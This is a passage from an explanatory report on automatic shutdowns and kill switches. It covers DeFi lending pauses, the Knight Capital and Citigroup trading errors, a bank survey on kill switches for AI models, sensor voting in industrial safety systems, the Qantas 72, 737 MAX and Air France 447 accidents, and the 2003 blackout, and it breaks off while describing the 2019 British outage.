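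A token's backing can disappear. Thompson (2026), in *How the rsETH Bridge Exploit Tested Aave’s Solvency*, describes an attack on a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. The attackers deposited unbacked rsETH, a token that is supposed to represent locked-up ether, in Aave as collateral, which put Aave's depositors at risk of losses. To catch this, a lending program would have to check that a token's backing exists as well as what the token is worth.

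### Who can pause a lending program?

Some programs in decentralised finance, the general name for financial services that run as programs on blockchains, have no off button. Venus had one, an emergency contract that a group of keyholders could activate together. Blizz Finance, a smaller program that used the same LUNA price, could not react in time because of its timelock, a compulsory delay before any change to the program takes effect. According to Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol*, Blizz lost everything, about $8.3 million. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt* reported that Blizz had no reserves and did not expect to reopen.

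Timelocks give users time to withdraw their money if insiders, or thieves who have stolen the insiders' keys, try to change the rules. But Zbandut and Goldstein (2026), in *Vault as a credit instrument*, count them among the features that make these loans riskier than conventional ones, because operators cannot step in during a crisis. Venus let its keyholders pause the program immediately, but restarting it required a public vote and a further 48-hour delay. A thief with the keys could therefore shut Venus down but could not use the pause power to take deposits.

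Even a fast pause depends on someone noticing the problem. Venus paused almost six hours after the feed stopped and two hours after staff spotted the wrong price. An automatic trigger based on the age of the price could have acted much sooner.

Pausing everything can also add to the losses. If a borrower owes $100 against collateral worth $120, liquidators can still repay the loan in full. But if the program freezes liquidations and the collateral then loses a quarter of its value, only $90 is left and depositors are $10 short. During the pause, depositors cannot withdraw, and borrowers may be unable to add collateral.

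A narrower pause avoids some of this. When the collateral price is too high, as with LUNA, the program needs to stop new borrowing against that token, but liquidations of other loans can continue. When the price is too low, as with wstETH, it needs to stop liquidations. In March 2026, Chaos Labs responded by cutting the wstETH borrowing limit to one wstETH. This contained the risk from new loans but did not help people who had already lost their collateral.

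Some Aave users asked for a breaker that would pause liquidations after an abnormal fall in a reported exchange rate. Chaos Labs replied that this could interfere with the price cap, which sometimes has to sit below the market rate to reject a manipulated one. The objection is only partly convincing, because the cap mainly exists to limit borrowing and could still do that while liquidations were paused. A short pause would also have added little risk in this case. The wstETH exchange rate normally changes by less than 0.1% a week, according to Chaos Labs, so loans in a closely related token would hardly have deteriorated within an hour. The same pause would be far riskier for a token like LUNA, which lost about 90% of its value in four hours.

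Restarting a program or its blockchain after an outage raises a similar problem, because automated liquidators can act within seconds, before borrowers can respond to the new price. Some programs therefore allow a grace period, during which borrowers can add collateral but nobody can liquidate them. Suppose a $100 loan requires $125 of collateral, and the collateral falls from $130 to $120 during an outage. A one-hour grace period would let the borrower add the missing $5. But if the price dropped another 20% in that hour and the borrower did nothing, the collateral would be worth only $96, and depositors would bear the $4 loss.

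## How do firms stop their own trading algorithms?

A trading firm checks each order against preset limits before sending it to an exchange. In case those limits fail, it also keeps a kill switch, which cancels an algorithm's open orders and blocks new ones. US and European rules require automatic limits, but serious failures still happen. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, and Citigroup mistakenly sold $1.4 billion of European shares in 2022. Both firms' systems produced many warnings, but most of them didn't stop any orders.

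### The checks on an order

The usual checks can be tried on the share-trading agent from the first section. Its price feed freezes at $48.50, and it buys 100 shares a minute until it has placed 21 orders. Suppose its broker applies these limits:

| Check | Example limit | When does it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Order price within 5% of the last price | Never |
| Size limit | 500 shares per order | Never |
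| Message limit | 10 messages a minute | Never |
| Repetition limit | 10 purchases, then off until a person restarts it | After 10 purchases |
| Position limit | 1,500 shares held | After 15 purchases |
| Loss limit | $1,000 a day | Never, if it uses the frozen price |
| Kill switch | A person cancels all orders and blocks new ones | When somebody notices |

The first three checks fail because each order looks normal. The price collar may take its last price from the frozen feed, in which case the order matches it. The loss limit also relies on that feed, so if the real price falls from $48 to $40 while the agent is buying, the account still values every share at $48.50 and shows a profit. The repetition and position limits work because they count the agent's own trades, which the broker knows without any data feed.

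A limit can be a hard block, which a trader cannot override, or a soft block, which displays a warning that the trader can dismiss. Citigroup's London desk had a soft block on single orders above $50 million and a hard block above $2 billion, according to a penalty decision by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (*Final Notice*, 2024). The gap between the two limits lets traders place unusually large orders on purpose, but a mistaken order for $1 billion would also go through if the trader dismissed the warning.

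### What the rules require

In the US, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The rule, reprinted in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, requires controls that reject orders over preset price or size limits, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit.

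These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own limits. The broker may delegate some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it may not delegate the financial limits. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule does not mention a kill switch. A capital limit rejects new orders, as a kill switch would, but it does not cancel orders already at the exchange.

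The EU's equivalent, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, does require a kill switch. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. It must also be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client, which lets it cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest alone. In ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm asked whether this meant a single button for everything, and the regulator replied by restating that the firm must be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately.

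A kill switch cancels orders but does not undo trades, so the firm still owns whatever the algorithm has bought. RTS 6 therefore requires a separate plan for managing those positions. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

Under RTS 6, price collars, size limits and message limits must be hard blocks, and a firm must also block orders that could breach its overall risk limits. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated person restarts it. A firm can override a block only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after risk staff verify the order and a designated person authorises it. The rules for monitoring losses after a trade are less strict, because the firm can choose how to respond.

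RTS 6 also requires both the trader in charge and risk staff who do not report to that trader to watch the algorithms in real time. Alerts from the monitoring systems must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

Every year, the firm must test its systems, including the kill switch, at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. This load may be too low to simulate a runaway program. The burst of messages that overloaded Nasdaq's central processor in August 2013 was more than 26 times the sender's usual peak.

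### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how abandoned code caused Knight's losses. One of Knight's programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

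In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. It reused the order marker, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of SMARS's eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

When the market opened on August 1, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending orders long after it had traded the right amount. Within 45 minutes, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of short positions. Knight's eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute of trading.

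From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Even a careful reader might have been reassured, since the wording suggests that the old code was off.

Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but nothing connected that limit to the orders. If the shares built up at a steady rate, the account passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff saw the position growing soon after the open, but their monitoring screen did not display the limit or send alerts, and it fell behind in heavy trading, so its figures were wrong. The account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from.

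A price collar did not help either, because it excluded orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, including these 212. The SEC suggests a simpler check that compares the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the program has already bought 2,000, something is wrong, whatever the market price. This check needs no outside data. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information.

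Knight's staff then made the problem worse. They searched for the fault while SMARS was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This left all eight servers with Power Peg, the old software that was causing the fault. Going back to old software is often a sensible repair, though, and it fixed the faulty price bands at the New York Stock Exchange in June 2024.

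Knight could have stopped the faulty orders by disconnecting SMARS from the market, even without knowing which server or code was at fault. It had no procedure for such incidents, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A shutdown would have interrupted real customers' orders, because SMARS handled at least about 1% of US share trading. But with losses of $10 million a minute, disconnecting SMARS before looking for the fault would almost certainly have been cheaper than leaving it running.

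Bad data had already cost Knight nearly $7.5 million ten months earlier. After a weekend test in October 2011, one desk mistakenly kept using the test data to generate price quotes when trading opened on Monday. Knight responded by limiting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after its first trade, and adding a checklist item. The SEC criticised these fixes as too narrow. Knight still had no way to test whether its systems were using stale data, and it had not considered whether its limits would stop bad orders that came from other systems or had other causes.

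Knight paid a $12 million penalty, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

Citigroup's London business had many more automatic limits than Knight did. On a UK public holiday, a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. At $7,684.40 a unit, this created a basket of sell orders in 349 stocks, worth about $444 billion.

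A missing data feed hid the mistake. The order screen normally calculated the basket's value by multiplying the number of units by the index's last closing price, which came from an outside feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1. The trader saw −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale, and did not check the other boxes, some of which showed the true total. An empty box would have been safer than a default price, because the trader would have known something was missing.

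The order system then displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the 711 were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The trader dismissed all the others with one click, including a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million. The message for that block contained no figure, only a notice that market data was lacking.

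A final window did show a single clear number for the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, but the trader was already sure that the order was right and clicked "OK". So the poor design of the first window cannot fully explain the mistake.

The FCA traces what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
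| Rejected on entry to the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, so they stopped 58 orders that were far too large but let the other 291 in the same basket continue. A hard block on the whole basket would have stopped every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and its limit was $4 billion by the time of the error. London added the same limit 11 days after the error. A basket almost 70 times the intended size would still pass a $4 billion limit, so limits on single orders matter too. Citigroup cut its hard block on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

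Another breaker was too loose. It suspended trading in a stock once the price had moved a set percentage since the order was placed. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day, it suspended only eight orders. It can be reasonable to widen a threshold when markets are volatile, but the change should have an end date.

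Citigroup sold only 0.3% of the basket, largely because the algorithm was designed to spread its orders over the whole day. The trader therefore had about 14 minutes to discover the error. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The staff monitoring for such errors missed this one. The usual monitoring desk was short of staff because of planned leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. The replacement desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds and did not pass them on. When the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the replacement desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket and followed up four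 hours later.

The alerts were fast enough to meet almost any standard, but they depended on somebody acting on them. The trader eventually noticed the mistake in a separate risk system, which showed that the desk had sold $800 million more than it owned when it should have been holding over $1 billion. This was the kind of check Knight lacked, a comparison of what the firm had traded with what it had meant to trade.

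The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. It also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had never followed a trade through all of them.

Other firms had weak controls too. The FCA reviewed other trading firms and found that most understood their duties under RTS 6, but compliance varied significantly (summarised in CMS's *FCA*). The crash also led ESMA and national regulators to review limits on orders across the EU in 2024, according to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*.

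### When a hard block causes a loss

Hard blocks can also do harm, especially if they stop only half of a transaction. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, which would move the client's holding from another bank. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two, and resubmitted the first part, for 2 million shares, to the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over.

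The purchase pushed up the closing price, but the price fell back the next morning and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's block worked correctly each time. But Citigroup's monitoring tool did not show that the two orders were linked or put the largest or most urgent alerts first. A firm that sends linked orders needs a block that stops either all of them or none.

### How many banks can switch off their AI models?

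The underlying survey does not support the widely repeated claim that 72% of US banks lack kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures. Wang and Saxena cite the figure in their study of trading agents, and it matches the American Banker headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

In April 2026, Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services, asked 230 US banking professionals which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for (*AI Risk and Governance Index*, 2026). Regulatory reporting was the most common answer (37.83%), followed by kill-switch protocols (34.35%). The company's press release (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) changed the meaning of the second answer by describing those respondents as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

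About a third of the bankers surveyed considered kill switches the weakest of the four areas, which is a reasonable cause for concern. But they did not have to say whether their bank had one, so the number of banks without a kill switch remains unknown. A banker whose bank had one could still consider it the weakest area, while a banker whose bank had none could be more worried about reporting. The survey also counted people, not banks. Because everyone had to choose one of four answers, any two answers would have totalled 50% if the choices had been evenly spread.

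Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, told American Banker that a bank with a switch also needs to decide in advance who can use it, what should trigger it and what will replace the model. He does not consider an untested switch a control. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US bank deposit insurer, doubted that most institutions would know when to use their switches, because they have not defined abnormal behaviour.

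Meghji also warned that switching off a model while it is working can cause an incident of its own. If a bank shuts down the model that screens payments for fraud, for example, it must either hold every payment or let them all through unchecked. Meghji recommends slowing the model first, then restricting what it can do, then requiring human approval, and stopping it only as a last resort. That order suits a model whose errors build up slowly. Knight's losses grew so quickly that working through the earlier steps could have cost tens of millions of dollars.

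## How do industrial safety systems decide which sensor to believe?

Chemical plants and refineries often measure a dangerous quantity with several sensors and shut down when a set number of them agree that something is wrong. This is called voting. It works very well when faults affect one sensor at a time, but poorly when a single fault affects them all. Shutting down helps only if the plant is safe once stopped. Aircraft also compare sensors, but they cannot stop in mid-air, and four accidents show how much harder that makes the problem.

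### A separate system that only stops things

A plant's ordinary control system keeps temperature, pressure and flow near their intended values. A safety instrumented system runs alongside it and acts only when a reading crosses a threshold, moving the plant to a safe state that engineers defined in advance. The international standard for these systems is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its first edition, IEC (2003), describes three parts: sensors, a logic solver that compares their readings with the threshold, and final elements that carry out the action, such as valves. For example, if the pressure in a reactor passes its limit, the logic solver might close the reactor's feed valve.

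The standard calls for a safety system separate from normal control because a control fault often causes the emergency. Suppose both rely on one pressure sensor, which sticks at a low value. The control system raises the pressure to correct the reading, and the safety system detects nothing unusual. The share-trading agent had the same weakness when its breaker read the same frozen feed. IEC's rules let a plant share a sensor this way only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

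After the safety system puts the plant in its safe state, it normally keeps the plant there until someone starts a reset. Plants also normally need a manual stop, such as an emergency button, that works without the logic solver. If a test reveals a dangerous fault in a safety system that has no backup, the operator must either move the plant to a safe state or repair the fault within a set time. During that time, other measures must provide at least as much protection as the working system would.

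All of this assumes that a safe state exists. Many plants have one, with the valves closed and the heating off. But IEC notes that some processes are safe only under continuous control. Examples include an aircraft in flight and a trading firm with large borrowed positions, which can still lose money after its algorithm stops.

### Voting and its formulas

Engineers describe voting rules as "M out of N". A two-out-of-three system has three sensors and trips when at least two of them cross the threshold. Comparing the median of the three readings with the threshold gives the same result, so blockchain oracles that publish a median also use a form of voting.

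The chance of a missed trip depends on how often sensors fail without anyone noticing. Let λ be the number of undetected dangerous failures per sensor per year, where a dangerous failure is one that would stop the sensor from registering an emergency. Let T be the number of years between tests. At time t after a test, the chance that a given sensor has failed is about λt, provided this is small. The average over the interval is λT/2. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, explains that the factor of 1/2 arises because a hidden failure lasts, on average, half the interval between tests before it is discovered.

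A two-out-of-three system misses an emergency if any two sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, and each has a chance of (λt)², so the total is about 3(λt)². The average over the interval is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ 3(λt)² dt = (λT)².

The same method gives the other formulas. The results below assume that each sensor fails unnoticed about once in fifty years (λ = 0.02 per year), that technicians test it annually (T = 1 year), and that the sensors fail independently.

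| Voting | Missed trip if | False trip if | Chance of missing an emergency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One out of one | The sensor fails | The sensor gives a false alarm | λT/2 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | Both fail | Either gives a false alarm | (λT)²/3 | 0.00013 |
| Two out of two | Either fails | Both give false alarms | λT | 0.02 |
| Two out of three | Any two fail | Any two give false alarms | (λT)² | 0.0004 |

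A second sensor therefore reduces one kind of failure and increases the other. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a textbook extract, compares voting schemes with a single channel. In its worked figures, one-out-of-two voting made missed trips about 48 times less likely but doubled the chance of a false trip. Two-out-of-two voting made false trips about 46 times less likely but doubled the chance of a missed one. Two-out-of-three voting made both about 15 times less likely. The case for paying for a third sensor is that it reduces both kinds of failure, which moving a threshold can't do.

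### When all the sensors fail together

The formulas above are too optimistic, because real sensors share causes of failure. One technician may miscalibrate all three sensors, or one blocked pipe may feed them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish its root cause from the coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several parts to that cause. For example, a wrong calibration table is a root cause, and using it on every sensor is the coupling factor.

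The simplest model assumes that a share β of dangerous failures disables every sensor together. Those failures behave like failures of a single sensor, so they add βλT/2. If β is 0.1, the two-out-of-three system has a chance of missing an emergency of about

(0.02 × 1)² + 0.1 × 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014.

Common causes now account for about 70% of the risk, and three sensors are roughly seven times better than one, down from 25 times in the first calculation. In this model, common causes account for most of the risk whenever β exceeds 2λT, which is only 4% here. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind would not bring the total below 0.001, but testing every six months would cut it to about 0.0006. A low enough β would also bring it below 0.001. Engineers try to lower β by using sensors from different makers or sensors that measure in different ways.

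The model is crude because it adds the same amount whatever the voting arrangement, although a shared fault might disable two sensors and leave the third working. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* corrects for this with a factor that depends on the arrangement. The consultancy exida points out that, counterintuitively, a higher β lowers the chance of a missed trip in two-out-of-two systems. One failed sensor disables such a system, so it is better for both to fail together than at separate times.

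A larger limitation is that the formulas cover only random hardware failures. IEC states that nobody can put a statistical rate on design mistakes, because the events that lead to them are too hard to predict. The formulas also leave out the rest of the system. If the only shut-off valve is as unreliable as one sensor, it adds another 0.01, so voting among the sensors makes little difference.

Three AI agents that vote on whether a news report is genuine resemble a two-out-of-three system, but voting helps less when the agents make the same errors. Suppose each agent believes 10% of forged reports. If their errors were independent, a majority would believe about 2.8% of forged reports. If half of each agent's errors were shared by all three, the figure would be nearly 6%, and if all were shared it would be 10%, the same as for one agent. Copies of one model that read the same article are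 probably close to that last case. This is consistent with the study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Voting among copies can still catch errors that vary from one run to the next. Using different models removes only one of the shared causes of error if every agent still reads the same forged article.

### Qantas 72: a filter with a short memory

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots, although only one of its three measuring units was faulty. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The first nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling.

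The faulty data were readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so a falsely high reading can make the flight computers push the nose down. The computers normally averaged the readings from the first two units and compared all three for consistency. If the first or second unit strayed too far from the others, the computers used an earlier stored value for 1.2 seconds.

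This worked for single spikes. But on flight 72, the faulty unit sent spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so a new spike arrived just as the remembered value expired, and the computers used the spike. If the true angle were 2° and the spike 50°, the average of the two units would be 26°, while the middle of the three readings would have stayed at 2°.

The unit had probably put the label of one measurement on the value of another, for example by sending an altitude marked as an angle. It passed the spikes on as valid, and none of its self-tests looked for this kind of error. The ATSB never established what triggered the fault. The unit's maker had not foreseen it, and Airbus had not found the weakness in the filter through its reviews and simulations. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, which was rare enough to satisfy the certification rules for a hazard of that severity.

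Airbus kept the averaging but removed the 1.2-second memory, according to a separate notice by the ATSB (2011). The new software also monitors each unit's angle readings and, if they are inconsistent, rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. The old filter handled each spike separately and resumed using the unit's data after 1.2 seconds. A long exclusion is better than a quick reset when two sound units remain, because the aircraft loses little without the third.

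### The 737 MAX: one sensor and repeated commands

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a program called MCAS could act on either one alone. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines made the controls feel too light in some unusual manoeuvres. When the angle grew too large, the program moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose.

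On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the aircraft then received more than 20 automatic nose-down commands in about six minutes. The pilots countered all but the last few before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59.2° higher than the right, and that aircraft crashed too, killing 157 people. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed reliance on a single sensor among nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash.

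The way MCAS reset made bad sensor data much more dangerous. A pilot could interrupt MCAS by pressing a switch that moved the stabiliser back, but releasing the switch reset the program. If the sensor still read high, a new command followed five seconds later. Each command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5° from its current position. The program limited each movement but not the total, much as a broker might cap the size of each order without capping the number of orders.

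The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, describes the faulty readings as "valid erroneous" data. The electronics could detect a broken circuit, but a bent or miscalibrated sensor sent a normal signal with a wrong value. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault. The cockpit display could warn of such a disagreement, but only if the airline had bought an optional gauge.

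The redesigned software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5° for a set time. The threshold allows for normal differences in airflow on the two sides of the aircraft. Two readings aren't enough to identify the faulty sensor, so the software doesn't choose between them. This works for MCAS because losing it is far less dangerous than having it act on a false reading. Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle rises too high, and capped its total effect so that pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.

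Boeing's original safety case relied on the pilots as the last circuit breaker. In simulator tests, its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the sensor fault that would trigger it. The test pilots therefore had to deal only with the stabiliser movement, while the pilots in the accidents also had a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, all caused by the same bad sensor. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response.

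On the flight before the Lion Air crash, different pilots met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA inferred that an average crew could do the same, and after the crash it ordered airlines to use a revised version of that procedure. The Ethiopian crew later apparently cut the power too, but the nose had already been pushed down, and the flight data suggest that someone restored power shortly before the crash. The FAA then set a stricter requirement that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

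### Air France 447: handing over to people

On June 1, 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board crashed even though its automatic systems had correctly detected bad data and stopped using it. Ice crystals had probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. This was a common-cause failure, because all the probes were in the same cloud.

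According to the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 a.m., followed by the automatic thrust control. The computers also switched to a simpler control mode that no longer protected against a stall. The crew received no clear message that the measured speeds differed. The captain was on a rest break, and neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

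The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and within a minute of the disconnection the aircraft was outside its safe flight limits. It stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the handover. The false speed readings that caused the disconnection lasted at most 61 seconds. The emergency procedure for them was mainly to set a suitable pitch and thrust.

A second filter made the stall harder to recognise. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. This silenced the stall warning, which had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, even as the stall deepened. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right correction, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A confused crew could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

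The BEA found that the safety plan had assumed the crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. Surprise prevented both, which the investigators called a "common failure mode". In the terms used for sensor voting, these two layers of protection had a high β, meaning that a large share of their failures came from a shared cause.

Stopping to ask a person is therefore a weak safe state for an AI agent if that person has little practice and only seconds to respond. A simple automatic fallback that holds the system steady would give the person time. On flight 447, such a fallback might have held pitch and thrust for a minute, though this may not have been enough in turbulence so near the aircraft's maximum altitude.

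### Attacks on readings and on safety systems

Unlike an accidental sensor fault, an attacker can choose which readings to falsify and when. The Stuxnet malware, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while showing operators recorded readings from normal operation, so the operators could have stopped the machines but saw no reason to. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers themselves. The controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the plant down, which led to the intrusion's discovery.

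The voting formulas don't help against an attacker who controls the network, because the attacker can falsify all three sensors as easily as one. The second edition of the standard, reissued with an amendment as IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), added a requirement to assess security risks. Some protective devices avoid the problem by using no data. Pressure pushes a spring-loaded relief valve open, whatever the screens show. The nearest equivalent for a trading agent may be an account that holds only as much money as its owner can afford to lose.

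### Bypasses and alarm fatigue

Technicians sometimes have to bypass, or disable, a safety function to test or repair it, and even a short bypass matters in a reliable system. If the two-out-of-three system above spends 24 hours a year fully bypassed while the plant is running, that adds 24/8,760, or about 0.0027, to the chance of missing an emergency, roughly tripling it from 0.0014 to 0.0041. Bypassing one sensor at a time is much safer, though the designer must decide whether the safety function should then require a signal from one or both of the remaining sensors.

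The greater danger is forgetting that a bypass is in place. IEC cites an alarm that sounds during a bypass as an example of good design. Citigroup tripled a threshold in March 2020 and, with no such reminder, left it there for two years.

Staff who have lost several days' production to false trips from a faulty sensor are tempted to disconnect it. A system that trips too easily can therefore end up missing real emergencies.

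Alarms have a similar problem, because people stop responding when most of them are false, which engineers call alarm fatigue. With a threshold of two standard deviations and a fault every hundred trading days, the share-trading agent from the first section would produce roughly 1,300 false alarms for each fault it caught. Even in a short emergency, false alarms can make people doubt real ones. Most of the warnings on Qantas 72 were spurious, and the BEA thought the Air France crew might have dismissed the stall warning partly because it had first sounded in two brief bursts that could have seemed false.

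When safety depends on a person responding to an alarm, the IEC counts the alarm as part of the safety system and requires it to be independent of normal control. The designer must also include the person's reliability when calculating the chance of failure. If an operator misses one alarm in ten, that adds about 0.1 to the chance of failure, roughly 70 times as much as the three sensors add.

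## When do automatic shutdowns spread a failure?

An automatic shutdown spreads a failure when it shifts work onto equipment that is already close to its own shutdown threshold. Power grids are the clearest example. Transmission lines and large generators have protective relays, devices that measure voltage, current and other quantities and open a circuit breaker when a reading crosses a threshold. Each relay protects one piece of equipment, usually well. But supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, so when one line or generator shuts off, others have to make up for it immediately.

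Suppose N identical lines share a load L, and each disconnects if it carries more than c. Once k lines have failed, the others stay connected only if

L / (N − k) ≤ c.

Four power lines sharing a 300 MW load equally carry 75 MW each. If each line's limit is 110 MW, they can lose one line, because the other three then carry 100 MW each. If a second line fails, the last two would have to carry 150 MW each, so their relays disconnect them both. In this failure, which engineers call a cascade, every relay protects its own line but the customers lose power.

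### August 14, 2003: overloads that resembled faults

The blackout of August 14, 2003 hit an area of the US and Canada with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began in Ohio, where relays disconnected several lines that had touched trees. The relays tripped correctly, because contact with a tree causes a real short circuit. The power then shifted to other lines and overloaded them.

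Many line relays use apparent impedance, which is voltage divided by current, as a trigger. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the impedance drops sharply. A heavy overload has a similar but milder effect. If the current doubles and the voltage falls to 90% of normal, the impedance falls to 45%.

A relay can usually tell a fault from an overload when it covers only its own line. But many relays also had a backup setting, zone 3, meant to catch faults well beyond the line if a nearer relay failed. To reach that far, zone 3 needs a higher impedance threshold, which a severe overload can cross. At 4:05:57 p.m. the Sammis-Star line, a major route into northern Ohio, tripped on zone 3 with no fault present. Another thirteen important lines tripped in much the same way within five minutes. The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, found that all these relays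 had worked according to their settings. By 4:13 p.m. more than 508 generating units had shut down.

The task force concluded that the relays had not caused the blackout but had greatly expanded and accelerated it. An overloaded line sags as it heats up, and may take 20 or 30 minutes to touch something. One Ohio line lasted 20 minutes at 160–180% of its rated load. The relays left operators almost no time to respond. If the relays had waited, operators might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to cut some demand around Cleveland, though nobody can be sure they would have used the time well.

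Automatic protection at power stations added to the problem by disconnecting some generators too early. It acted when the voltage fell to 90% of normal, although motors generally keep running down to about 70%. The task force suggested that any such threshold should be no higher than 80%.

Some disconnections helped, however. Long lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped early, which cut the unstable region off from the rest of the eastern grid. Most of New England also separated and kept its power, because its generators could roughly meet its own demand. Generators that shut down undamaged could help restart the grid afterwards.

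### August 9, 2019: a threshold for small generators

Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 4:52 p.m. on August 9, 2019. The line's protection cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, and the line was back in service 20 seconds later. Meanwhile generators had started to disconnect, as ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), from Great Britain's grid operator, describes:

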